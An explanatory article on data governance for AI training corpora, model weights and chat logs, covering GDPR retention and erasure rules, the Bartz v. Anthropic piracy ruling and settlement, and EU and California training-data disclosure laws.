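# Data governance for AI training corpora, model weights and interaction logs

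## Three kinds of data and how their lifecycles differ

Data governance is the set of rules an organisation uses to decide who may see its data, what they may do with it and how long to keep it. Most large companies have such rules for payrolls, contracts and customer files. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also hold three kinds of data that fit those rules badly: the material used to train their models, the numbers that training produces, and the records of what users and models write to each other. Lawsuits, new laws, company policies and security incidents have tested the rules for all three, mostly since 2023.

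### What a developer holds

A training corpus is the text, images, code and other material on which a developer trains a model, at any stage of training. For language models such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, much of it comes from the web. Researchers measure corpora in tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into before training. FineWeb, an English corpus that anyone can download, held 15 trillion tokens at its release, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), and has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). A code corpus in the 2026 paper has about 250 billion tokens in about 880 gigabytes, or 3.5 bytes per token. At that rate, FineWeb would fill about 65 terabytes at its current size. This estimate is rough because prose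 and code split into tokens differently. The leading companies seldom publish the size of their corpora.

Data engineers gather and filter the training corpus, and researchers train the model on it. A leak would give a rival the filtered data, let authors see whose work the developer had copied, and expose any personal details the filters had missed.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Developers commonly store each number in one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which is a small fraction of FineWeb's size and fits on a portable drive. Every group of servers that answers users has to load the weights, and researchers load them for experiments, but hardly anyone needs to carry the files around. OpenAI says it keeps weights out of its main code repository, where staff could see technical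 details of projects other than their own, according to UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці*, which relays reporting by the broadcaster NDTV. A thief with the weights would have the finished product without paying for the training, and would escape the filters, monitoring and account bans the developer uses to limit misuse on its own servers.

An interaction log records users' prompts, the model's outputs and session data such as the time and the account. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs in 2025, the company objected that it would have to keep billions of them, according to *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Katten. A thousand-word conversation takes up about six kilobytes, so a billion of them would come to about six terabytes of text, not counting images and uploaded files.

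Many more people have a reason to open the logs than the weights. Engineers search them for faults, safety staff for misuse, and training teams for training material. Outsiders read them too. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* reports that the news site 404 Media found in September 2026 that OpenAI was using hundreds of people hired through contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A leak of logs harms the people who wrote the messages and the people they wrote about, who may never have had an account.

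### What an ordinary data policy takes for granted

Under a conventional corporate policy, someone gives each record a class (public, internal, confidential and so on), states its purpose, sets a retention period, and deletes it when the period ends. For example, a personnel department marks a job application confidential, uses it to fill one post, keeps it for perhaps a year in case the rejected applicant sues, and then deletes it. This works because the application is in a known place, has one use and leaves nothing behind once deleted.

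European law has turned much the same picture into obligations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), available on EUR-Lex, covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process it further in a way incompatible with them. Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require. Storage limitation depends on purpose limitation because, as Thomas Helbing points out in *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, nobody can work out a storage period for data that has no specified purpose.

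Article 17 gives people a right to erasure. They can require an organisation to erase data about them without undue delay on any of several grounds, such as that they have withdrawn their consent or that the data is no longer needed for its original purpose. The right has exceptions, including for data needed for a legal claim.

Who has to carry out the erasure depends on Article 4's distinction between controllers and processors. A controller determines the purposes and means of the processing, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, an employer that gives its staff Claude accounts is the controller and Anthropic is its processor, but Anthropic is the controller for the chats of people who sign up on their own. A processor's contract must oblige it to delete or return the data at the end of the service, whichever the controller chooses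 (Article 28(3)(g)), so an employee who wants a work chat erased has to ask the employer.

Business customers can also negotiate how long their data is kept. By default, Anthropic deletes what they send through its API within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* With some customers it agrees to zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing a request, with narrow exceptions.

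These rules may soon change slightly. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the amendments would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, but clarify when someone counts as identifiable and allow some processing of sensitive data in AI development, with safeguards. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until it adopts its own position.

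### Where the assumptions fail

A corpus is copied to new places and put to new uses. FineWeb's developers filtered and deduplicated 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They then used a classifier to select the most educational pages for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) filtered the full FineWeb again to make a new corpus. *EngGPT2* (2026) took data in five European languages for its model from FineWeb-2, a sister corpus in other languages.

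A person whose phone number is in a published training corpus has little chance of getting it removed from every copy. FineWeb-2 masks e-mail addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain. People can request removal through a form, but this can only clean the publisher's own copy. For copies that others have already downloaded, Article 17(2) of the GDPR only requires a controller that has published personal data to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the erasure request. The publisher of a free download seldom knows who those controllers are.

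The retention period is also a problem. If the purpose of a corpus is to train language models, the data remains necessary for as long as the developer keeps making them. Article 5 allows longer storage for scientific research, but how far a company training a commercial product can rely on that is debatable. The member states' position includes a new definition of "scientific research" that would affect this.

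Deleting a training corpus does not change the weights of a model already trained on it, so the model keeps any passages it has memorised, that is, retained in a form that can be reproduced. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but a developer cannot do the same with stolen weights, which work for as long as the thief has hardware to run them. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come before the theft, which is why the research organisation RAND grades it on a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, by how strong an attacker it can withstand.

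A logged conversation starts as a service record. If the developer trains on it, it also becomes part of a training corpus and influences the model's weights. OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for training unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

A company can also change its rules on training after users have opted out. Through its Daybreak Blue service, OpenAI gives vetted security specialists a model with looser restrictions on defensive work. Specialists who wanted individual access had to opt out of training in their account settings. OpenAI then told them that from 29 November 2026 it would train on their Daybreak Blue sessions in personal accounts anyway, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). These sessions can contain unrepaired flaws in other companies' products. After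 complaints, OpenAI promised a separate opt-out, without details at first. Business accounts and customers with zero data retention kept their old terms. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle is meant for such cases, but it does not ban every new use. Article 6(4) requires the controller to weigh, among other things, how the new purpose relates to the old one and how the change could affect the people concerned.

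### One conversation, six copies

Suppose a woman who lives in Dublin and works for an American firm has a personal Claude account, and has left on the setting that lets Anthropic train on her chats. She tells Claude about her depression and a dispute with her manager, and asks for help with a letter. A month later she changes her mind and deletes the conversation. Because the account is her own, Anthropic is the data controller, and the retention periods in its help article for consumer accounts, *How long do you store my data?*, apply to her.

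The copy in her account history is the only one the user can delete directly. It disappears at once, so neither she nor anyone who picks up her phone can read it there. ChatGPT works the same way, except that a file she saved separately remains after she deletes the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

Her click also starts the deletion process on the company's servers. Anthropic deletes the conversation from its back-end storage within 30 days, and OpenAI schedules deletion within the same period. It is less clear when backup copies are deleted. Companies commonly let a whole backup expire instead of removing single records from it, and Anthropic's article gives no separate period for this. OpenAI's article gives one only for files in ChatGPT's Library, which may stay in backups for up to 30 more days. Only the company can delete these copies. Once the last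 of them is gone, nobody can restore the text from those systems. Deletion then has the same effect on the chat as it had on the job application, but it takes some weeks longer.

The outcome would differ if Anthropic's automated safety systems had flagged the conversation, for example because she had written in anger about hurting her manager. Anthropic may then keep the text for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for up to seven. Her own deletion does not appear to shorten either period. If the company used both periods in full, it would spend the last five years holding a score that marks her as a likely rule-breaker, without the text needed to check it. A safety copy can also leave the company, and deletion by Anthropic would not remove it from a police file. In October 2026 a Florida woman faced charges after Anthropic's system had flagged her Claude conversations for human review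 and the company had contacted the police, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*.

Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of a user's chat in its training pipeline for up to five years. De-identification removes names and other identifying details, which makes a record harder to trace to a person, but a diagnosis, an employer and a city may still be enough to identify someone. Anthropic says that it will not train future models on a chat that the user has deleted. To keep that promise, it must either exclude the chat before de-identifying it or keep a key that links the copy to the user's account. With such a key, the copy would probably still count as personal data under the GDPR. OpenAI, by contrast, exempts from its 30-day deletion any chat that it has already de-identified and disconnected from the account, a step that also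 removes the means of finding that user's copy.

If Anthropic had already started a training run with her chat in it, she is too late to withdraw it from that run. The company states that a user's data stays in runs under way and in models it has finished training. The model doesn't store her chat as a separate file that an engineer could delete. Anthropic could retrain the model without the chat, or try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining from the start. A regulator or a court could order the company to destroy the model. None of these is a realistic response to one person's request. One chat probably leaves only a slight trace in a large model, but Anthropic would find it hard to prove to her that nothing remains.

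The last copy is in a lawyer's evidence file, and here the law may forbid her to delete her chats. If she sues her employer in an American federal court, her chats are evidence like any e-mail. Katten notes that the duty to hand over electronic records extends to data on someone else's servers, and that a user who can log in and export her history probably controls it. If she deleted a relevant chat once a lawsuit was in prospect, she could face sanctions. She also couldn't count on keeping it secret. TechRadar reports that in *US v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to treat a defendant's Claude conversations as privileged, as letters to a lawyer are. Once the other side has the chat, the court and the lawyers decide when that copy is deleted, ordinarily after the last appeal. Deleting it then does little about anything already read out in open court.

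A lawsuit can also keep a user's data from being deleted, even if she is not a party to it. A court may issue a preservation order, which requires the holder to keep possible evidence that it would otherwise delete. The 2025 order against OpenAI covered chats that users had asked the company to delete and chats that privacy laws required it to delete. For users in Europe, this fits awkwardly with Article 17 of the GDPR. The article's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so on its wording an American order would not qualify, and the company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

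A rule for a corpus, a set of weights or a log has to specify whom the holder must keep out, what the holder may use the data for, and when the holder must destroy or keep it. These requirements interfere with one another. For example, if a safety team keeps flagged chats for two years, for a purpose most people would accept, a thief or an opposing lawyer also has two years to obtain them.

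## Pirated books in a training library: Bartz v. Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in August 2024, three American authors sued Anthropic over the books it had collected for training, which it had no plan to delete. A judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books but had no right to fill a permanent library with pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. *Bartz* is the clearest American ruling on why the law may treat three acts differently: acquiring a corpus, keeping it and training on it.

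### How Anthropic built its library

In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic acquired pirated books. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). These figures count files, so one title could be counted several times. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example.

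The company later became wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had headed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to major publishers about licences but let those conversations lapse, and instead bought printed books in bulk, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic acquired millions of books this way, including every title in the lawsuit.

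The pirated and scanned files both went into what staff called a research library. Engineers chose different subsets of it to train different models, but could also use it for other things. The plan was to "store everything forever", including books that no model would train on. Hundreds of engineers could open and copy the files, and Alsup found no internal controls on access or use. In data policy terms, the library had no retention period and no specified purpose.

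Bartz sued with the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. They argued that Anthropic had infringed their copyrights by pirating copies of their books for the library and by copying the books again for training. They did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work.

### Alsup's ruling

American copyright law excuses some unauthorised copying as fair use. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market. The first factor favours a "transformative" use, which puts the work to a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Anthropic asked Alsup to rule on this defence before trial.

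Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train models, and that this purpose excused every copy it made along the way. The authors replied that building a library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with them, so each set of copies needed its own justification.

Judge Alsup readily found that training the models was fair use. He assumed for the sake of argument that they had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, and still called the use "exceedingly transformative". He reasoned that people also read books, remember them and draw on them when they write, and nobody expects them to pay each time. Anthropic had copied whole books, but he held that what mattered was how much of the text reached the public, and software filtered out infringing passages before they reached users. When the authors objected that training would lead to a flood of competing books, Alsup answered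 that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He added that it would have been a different case if Claude's users had received infringing text.

Anthropic again cited training to justify scanning the printed books. Alsup ruled for the company on a narrower ground. Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and could keep it as long as it liked. Each scan replaced a paper copy that the contractors destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow, and Anthropic did not share the scans outside the company. The digital files were easier to store and search.

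That reasoning did not apply to the pirated files, because Anthropic had never bought copies for them to replace. It could have bought the books, as it later did, so each download displaced a sale. Training did not justify the downloads either, because Anthropic kept books even after deciding not to train on them, or not to train on them again. The table gives Alsup's finding on each factor, for or against fair use.

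| Copies | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount taken | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made to train models | For | Against | For | For | Fair use |
| Scanned from purchased books | For | Against | For | Neutral | Fair use |
| Pirated for the library | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair use |

Alsup did not decide whether a developer could justify pirating a book if it trained on the book at once and then deleted it. He doubted that anyone could justify this if the book was on sale, but he did not need to rule because Anthropic had kept its copies. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, stresses the same gap. Alsup also declined to rule on copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had supplied too little evidence about them.

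The claims over the pirated copies were due to go to trial in December 2025. Anthropic had lost its main defence, but no jury decided what it owed.

### The settlement

American law lets a court award damages within a fixed range for each infringed work, without proof of the author's loss. For the 482,460 works on the final list, the range would have been about $360 million to $72 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The upper figure assumes wilful infringement and the maximum of $150,000 for every book, which a jury might never have awarded. Even so, Anthropic had good reason to avoid the trial, although it had won on the question of training.

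The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion plus interest in four instalments, or about $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and costs. Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work above 500,000. To qualify, a book in the LibGen or PiLiMi files needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a copyright registered in the United States in time. Removing duplicates and applying these conditions reduced seven million files to fewer than 500,000 works, and many authors whose books were pirated got nothing.

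For comparison, Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* mentions a deal in which HarperCollins licensed books to a technology company for $5,000 each, shared between author and publisher. Anthropic paid less per book but did not get a licence. The settlement releases only claims over Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over later training and over anything a model outputs.

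Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and all copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It may keep the scanned books. The destruction clause does not mention Books3. Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, but need not publish the certificate. It may also keep any files that a court order or other legal duty requires it to preserve. This exception may matter a good deal because authors who left the settlement have sued separately and could need the same files as evidence.

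The agreement does not require Anthropic to retrain or delete any model. In it, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any commercially released language model. This is compatible with Alsup's finding that the company had trained models on portions of both, if those models were not released commercially. The statement does not cover Books3. The settlement does not address whether a model that has memorised a book is itself a copy, which the company might then have to destroy.

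Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog for authors, reports that rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91%. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million, which left roughly $3,127 for each claimed work. She said that those who thought the sum too small had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

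Two groups of lawyers appealed over their share of the fees, and one author filed a late appeal against the settlement itself. The parties treated the agreement as in force unless a court let the late appeal proceed, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. The first payments went out in late November 2026. Authors and publishers were due about $2,200 per work, some 70% of the total, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026), citing the novelist Courtney Milan. That share matches the first three instalments, which come to $1.05 billion. The rest should follow early in 2027.

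Authors and publishers now disagree about how to divide the money. The default for most books is an equal split, which many authors resent, but textbooks have no default. An association of textbook authors told the court in October 2026 that some publishers were claiming 85% to 95% of the award for a title (Gary, 2026, *Accord Anthropic*). Those claims are disputed, and the court has not endorsed any such share.

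### Whether a developer needs to keep its sources

In *Bartz*, the infringement was downloading the pirated books, not keeping them too long. Copyright gives an author control over copying and distribution, but it doesn't limit how long the owner of a lawful copy may keep it, and Alsup let Anthropic keep its scans forever. Keeping the pirated files mattered because Anthropic could hardly claim to have copied a book for training when it had decided not to train on that book and still kept it.

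A deletion rule would therefore have improved Anthropic's position without making it safe. If staff had deleted each pirated file after its last use in training, the company could have argued the question that Alsup left open, but it would still have had to overcome his doubts. Buying the books first would have avoided the problem, and a second-hand copy of most titles would have cost a tiny fraction of $3,000.

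Developers have serious reasons to keep their source files. If a model reproduces a page of a novel, an engineer trying to find out why needs to know whether the novel was in the corpus, how often that page appeared, and whether the model could have learned it from reviews that quoted it. The engineer can answer only the first of these questions from a list of titles. Anyone who wants to repeat a training run exactly also needs the same text in the same form, and a developer accused of copying may need the files to show what it did.

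Legal defence is a weaker reason to keep the books than it seems. Alsup complained that Anthropic had not shown which copies it used for which models. The company had handed over a spreadsheet of its training mixes and then taken it back, and he held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. He lacked a record of provenance, meaning where each book came from and what the company did with it. A developer can delete the books and still keep such a record, in much more detail than the public summaries that some laws now require. Once a lawsuit is in prospect, though, it may have to keep the books as well.

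Nothing fully substitutes for the text when auditing or repeating a training run. The obvious compromise is a restricted archive, in which the developer keeps the exact files it trained on and a few auditors can open them, but engineers looking for new material cannot. As a precedent, Alsup noted that Google and university libraries went to great lengths to secure the copies when they scanned books, using both technical measures and contracts. A restricted archive would also make it harder to argue that the developer was building a general library, since the files would have a stated purpose and nobody could easily use them for another.

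This works for books the developer bought or licensed. It does not fix the problem with a pirated collection, because restricting access to a file does not make the original download lawful. The best argument for keeping any permanent archive may come from a footnote in Alsup's order. He observed that for some fair uses, such as checking essays for plagiarism, keeping a copy is part of the use itself. He did not think training was one of them. But a filter that stops a model from reciting a book may also need a copy of the book to compare with the output. Neither side had raised the copies behind Claude's filters, so he did not rule on them.

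An archive of books that complies with copyright law can still violate data protection law. A scanned biography, for example, may contain personal data about living people, and the GDPR's storage limits apply to that data even if the company bought the book.

### Later rulings and lawsuits

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Both judges found training highly transformative, but they disagreed about its effect on the market. Chhabria's ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) begins with the danger that generative AI will flood the market and weaken people's incentive to create. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases, but Meta won because the authors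 had brought too little evidence of market harm.

The judges also differed on how to treat the downloads. Chhabria did not treat them as a separate use and judged them by the training they were for. Alsup would have asked what else Meta did with the files. This difference could decide a case. Under Chhabria's approach, a developer with pirated sources can win if the authors fail to prove harm to their market, whereas under Alsup's it probably loses over the library before the court considers the model. Neither ruling binds other judges, and Thubron points out in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that no appeals court will review Alsup's in this case because Anthropic settled.

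Music publishers have nevertheless taken up the point about piracy in a $3 billion suit, described by Thubron, that accuses Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 songs and other works. The sum equals the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work for 20,000 works. Anthropic disputes the claims, and the music cases were still at a preliminary stage when it filed to go public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Similar copyright suits against OpenAI and other developers continue.

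The forum Reddit also sued Anthropic, in June 2025, over the company's use of its data. In September 2026, NDTV Profit reports, a court narrowed the case to breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition. Like the authors' claim over the library, Reddit's claim is about how Anthropic obtained and used the material, but Anthropic cannot rely on fair use here because it is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

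## Public records of training data: the EU summary template and California's AB 2013

A developer's own record of where its training data came from stays private unless it comes out in a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) now require developers to publish a shorter summary of their training data. In principle, an author could use these summaries to find out, without suing, whether a company had trained on her work, but those the largest developers have published so far are too general for that.

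### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their training data for the authorities and publish a summary of it. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products.

The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities that describes what data it used, where the data came from, how it selected the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. National authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit for these models, can request this documentation. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

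Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. They make no such promise about the training corpus, so a developer that had described its files properly could delete them all and still keep to this part of the Code. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

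The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), a six-page form that requires a version number and links to earlier versions. The table lists the other main fields with OpenAI's answers from its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release.

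| Field | What the provider must state | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, any earlier model it modifies, EU release date | Not a modification; 3 September 2026 |
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of content | More than 10 trillion tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Latest data | When collection ended | 6 August 2026 at the latest |
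| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, for text; the rest by type |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rights holders | "Other", with a note on partnerships |
| Other private data | Whether it used any, with names only if publicly known | Yes, from unnamed partners |
| Crawled data | Crawler's name and behaviour, period, most relevant domain names | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; categories of site |
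| User data | Whether it trained on interactions with this model, or with its other services | No for this model; yes for services such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used AI-generated data, and from which models | Yes, from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Other sources | A description of anything else | Material written by OpenAI, its vendors and hired professionals |
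| Opt-outs | How it respects rights holders' refusals | GPTBot obeys robots.txt, a file of instructions that sites publish for crawlers |
| Illegal content | How it removes such content | Keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers |

### What readers can learn from the summaries

The size ranges are very wide. The FineWeb corpus alone would fall in the top range for text. OpenAI also names Common Crawl without dating the snapshots it used, so the owner of a website that appears in only some snapshots cannot tell whether OpenAI trained on the site.

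The field for crawled domains should help authors most. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that providers must list the websites from which they took the most data. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. OpenAI gave only categories, such as patent repositories and "document-hosting and sharing services", which on its face falls short of the requirement. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

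OpenAI's dates are also hard to interpret. In its EU summary, the collection period for crawled data begins in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so the data must include pages that somebody else collected. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its separate summary for California, says it began collecting data around 2018. The two dates may be compatible if the EU one includes old web archives, but a reader cannot check this.

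The first box of the answer about user data could mislead a reader who stops there. In it, OpenAI says that it did not train on interactions with GPT-6 Astra, but a new model has few interactions before its release. In the next box, OpenAI says that it may have used interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. A ChatGPT user who never opted out still cannot tell whether her chats went into the corpus.

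A few of the answers are still useful. A site owner who learns the name GPTBot can block that crawler, although this does not affect pages already collected. Researchers can see that OpenAI trained Astra partly on the output of its own earlier models and also relied on other companies' models, though they cannot see which ones.

Blankvoort and colleagues graded the summaries by splitting the template into 242 questions, scoring each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and giving more weight to important questions. In January 2026 they found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and assessed five documents from other developers. The document for Apertus, an open model from a Swiss project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which resembled the template but did not claim to be the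 official summary, scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered one question about its data by stating that it follows all laws on personal information.

These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much the public learns. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for a model it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail. It requires names mainly for sources that are already public, such as downloadable datasets and websites, and protects commercial deals. Open projects like Apertus therefore have the least to lose by completing it well. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives DeepSeek-V4, one of the commercial models graded since then, a D+ on both measures and lists the summary for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as still under evaluation.

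### AB 2013

California's law came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, both free and paid, that were released since the start of 2022 and are available to Californians. Developers must post a summary of the training data on their website before releasing a system or substantially modifying one, for example by retraining it. The law exempts some security, aviation and national defence systems, but not small companies.

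The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics that a summary must address. The developer must state:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which it may give as a range, and their types
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
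- whether the datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why it cleaned or modified the data
- when it collected the data and when it first used it
- whether it used synthetic data

Unlike the EU template, AB 2013 requires developers to say directly whether their data includes copyrighted works and personal information. For any corpus taken from the open web, the accurate answer to both is yes, so the answers hardly distinguish developers. Whether a developer paid for its data is more revealing, but only if the developer answers for each dataset separately. Anthropic, for example, could truthfully have said that it bought books for training even though it also held millions of pirated ones.

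The first summaries are brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together, names broad sources such as public data, partners and users, and puts the size at trillions of tokens. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, follows the order of the statute more closely in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). The item on sources and owners mentions public, licensed and proprietary datasets but names no owner except Inflection itself. The statement does disclose that some of the proprietary data is "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that Inflection trained on the outputs of another model. An illustrator could learn almost nothing from either document about whether the company had used her drawings.

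AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, but California's attorney general can enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. Its effect therefore depends on how much detail the attorney general insists on.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak, against the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and taking its trade secrets without compensation, against the Fifth. It also called the law too vague to follow.

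On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continues. He treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product. Courts protect such speech less than political opinion, so California did not have to meet the strictest test. He accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had offered only "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown what was special about its own data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. He ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so the constitutional questions remain open.

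xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, appeared sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They mentioned recent decisions in which the court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force.

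### Disclosure and trade secrets

xAI has a serious argument that publishing a trade secret cannot be undone. Its complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. If it published its sources and a court later struck down the law, xAI could take down the page, but its competitors would already have read it.

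California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The state's supporters point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have complied without apparent harm. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that backs the law, also objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secret. This objection is only partly convincing, because a company's choice of which works to collect can be valuable even when it owns none of them.

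The example of OpenAI and Anthropic is also weaker than it looks, because they disclosed little in order to comply. If vague summaries satisfy the law, publishing one would do xAI little harm but would also be of little use to the public. If California required companies to name their datasets, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's trade-secret claim would be stronger. Judge Danielle Forrest touched on this at the hearing when she asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

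Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders cannot find problems in data they know nothing about. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares an AB 2013 summary to the list of ingredients on food. It mentions a dataset behind an early image generator in which researchers found images of child sexual abuse. But the researchers found them because they could inspect the dataset, and AB 2013 does not require that access. A summary on the 12 topics would probably have described the dataset as images from the web.

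According to Whitmer and Rashkovich, xAI told the trial court that consumers do not care about training data. Even if most consumers do not, an author whose books a company has copied does, and an employer choosing a hiring tool might.

Developers can disclose more without giving the information to rivals. A regulator can read confidential documentation, as under the AI Act, although that does not help an author who wants to sue. A developer could also tell a website's verified owner whether it had crawled her site. Rivals could not use this to assemble a full list of crawled sites.

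### Five proposals for controlling data

Some researchers want governments to control training data as well as require companies to describe it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes five measures intended to keep the most capable models from learning dangerous skills, such as how to design biological weapons. The paper acknowledges that data is harder to control than computing power, because advanced chips are physical objects that need large data centres, whereas anyone can easily copy a dataset and the original owner may never notice.

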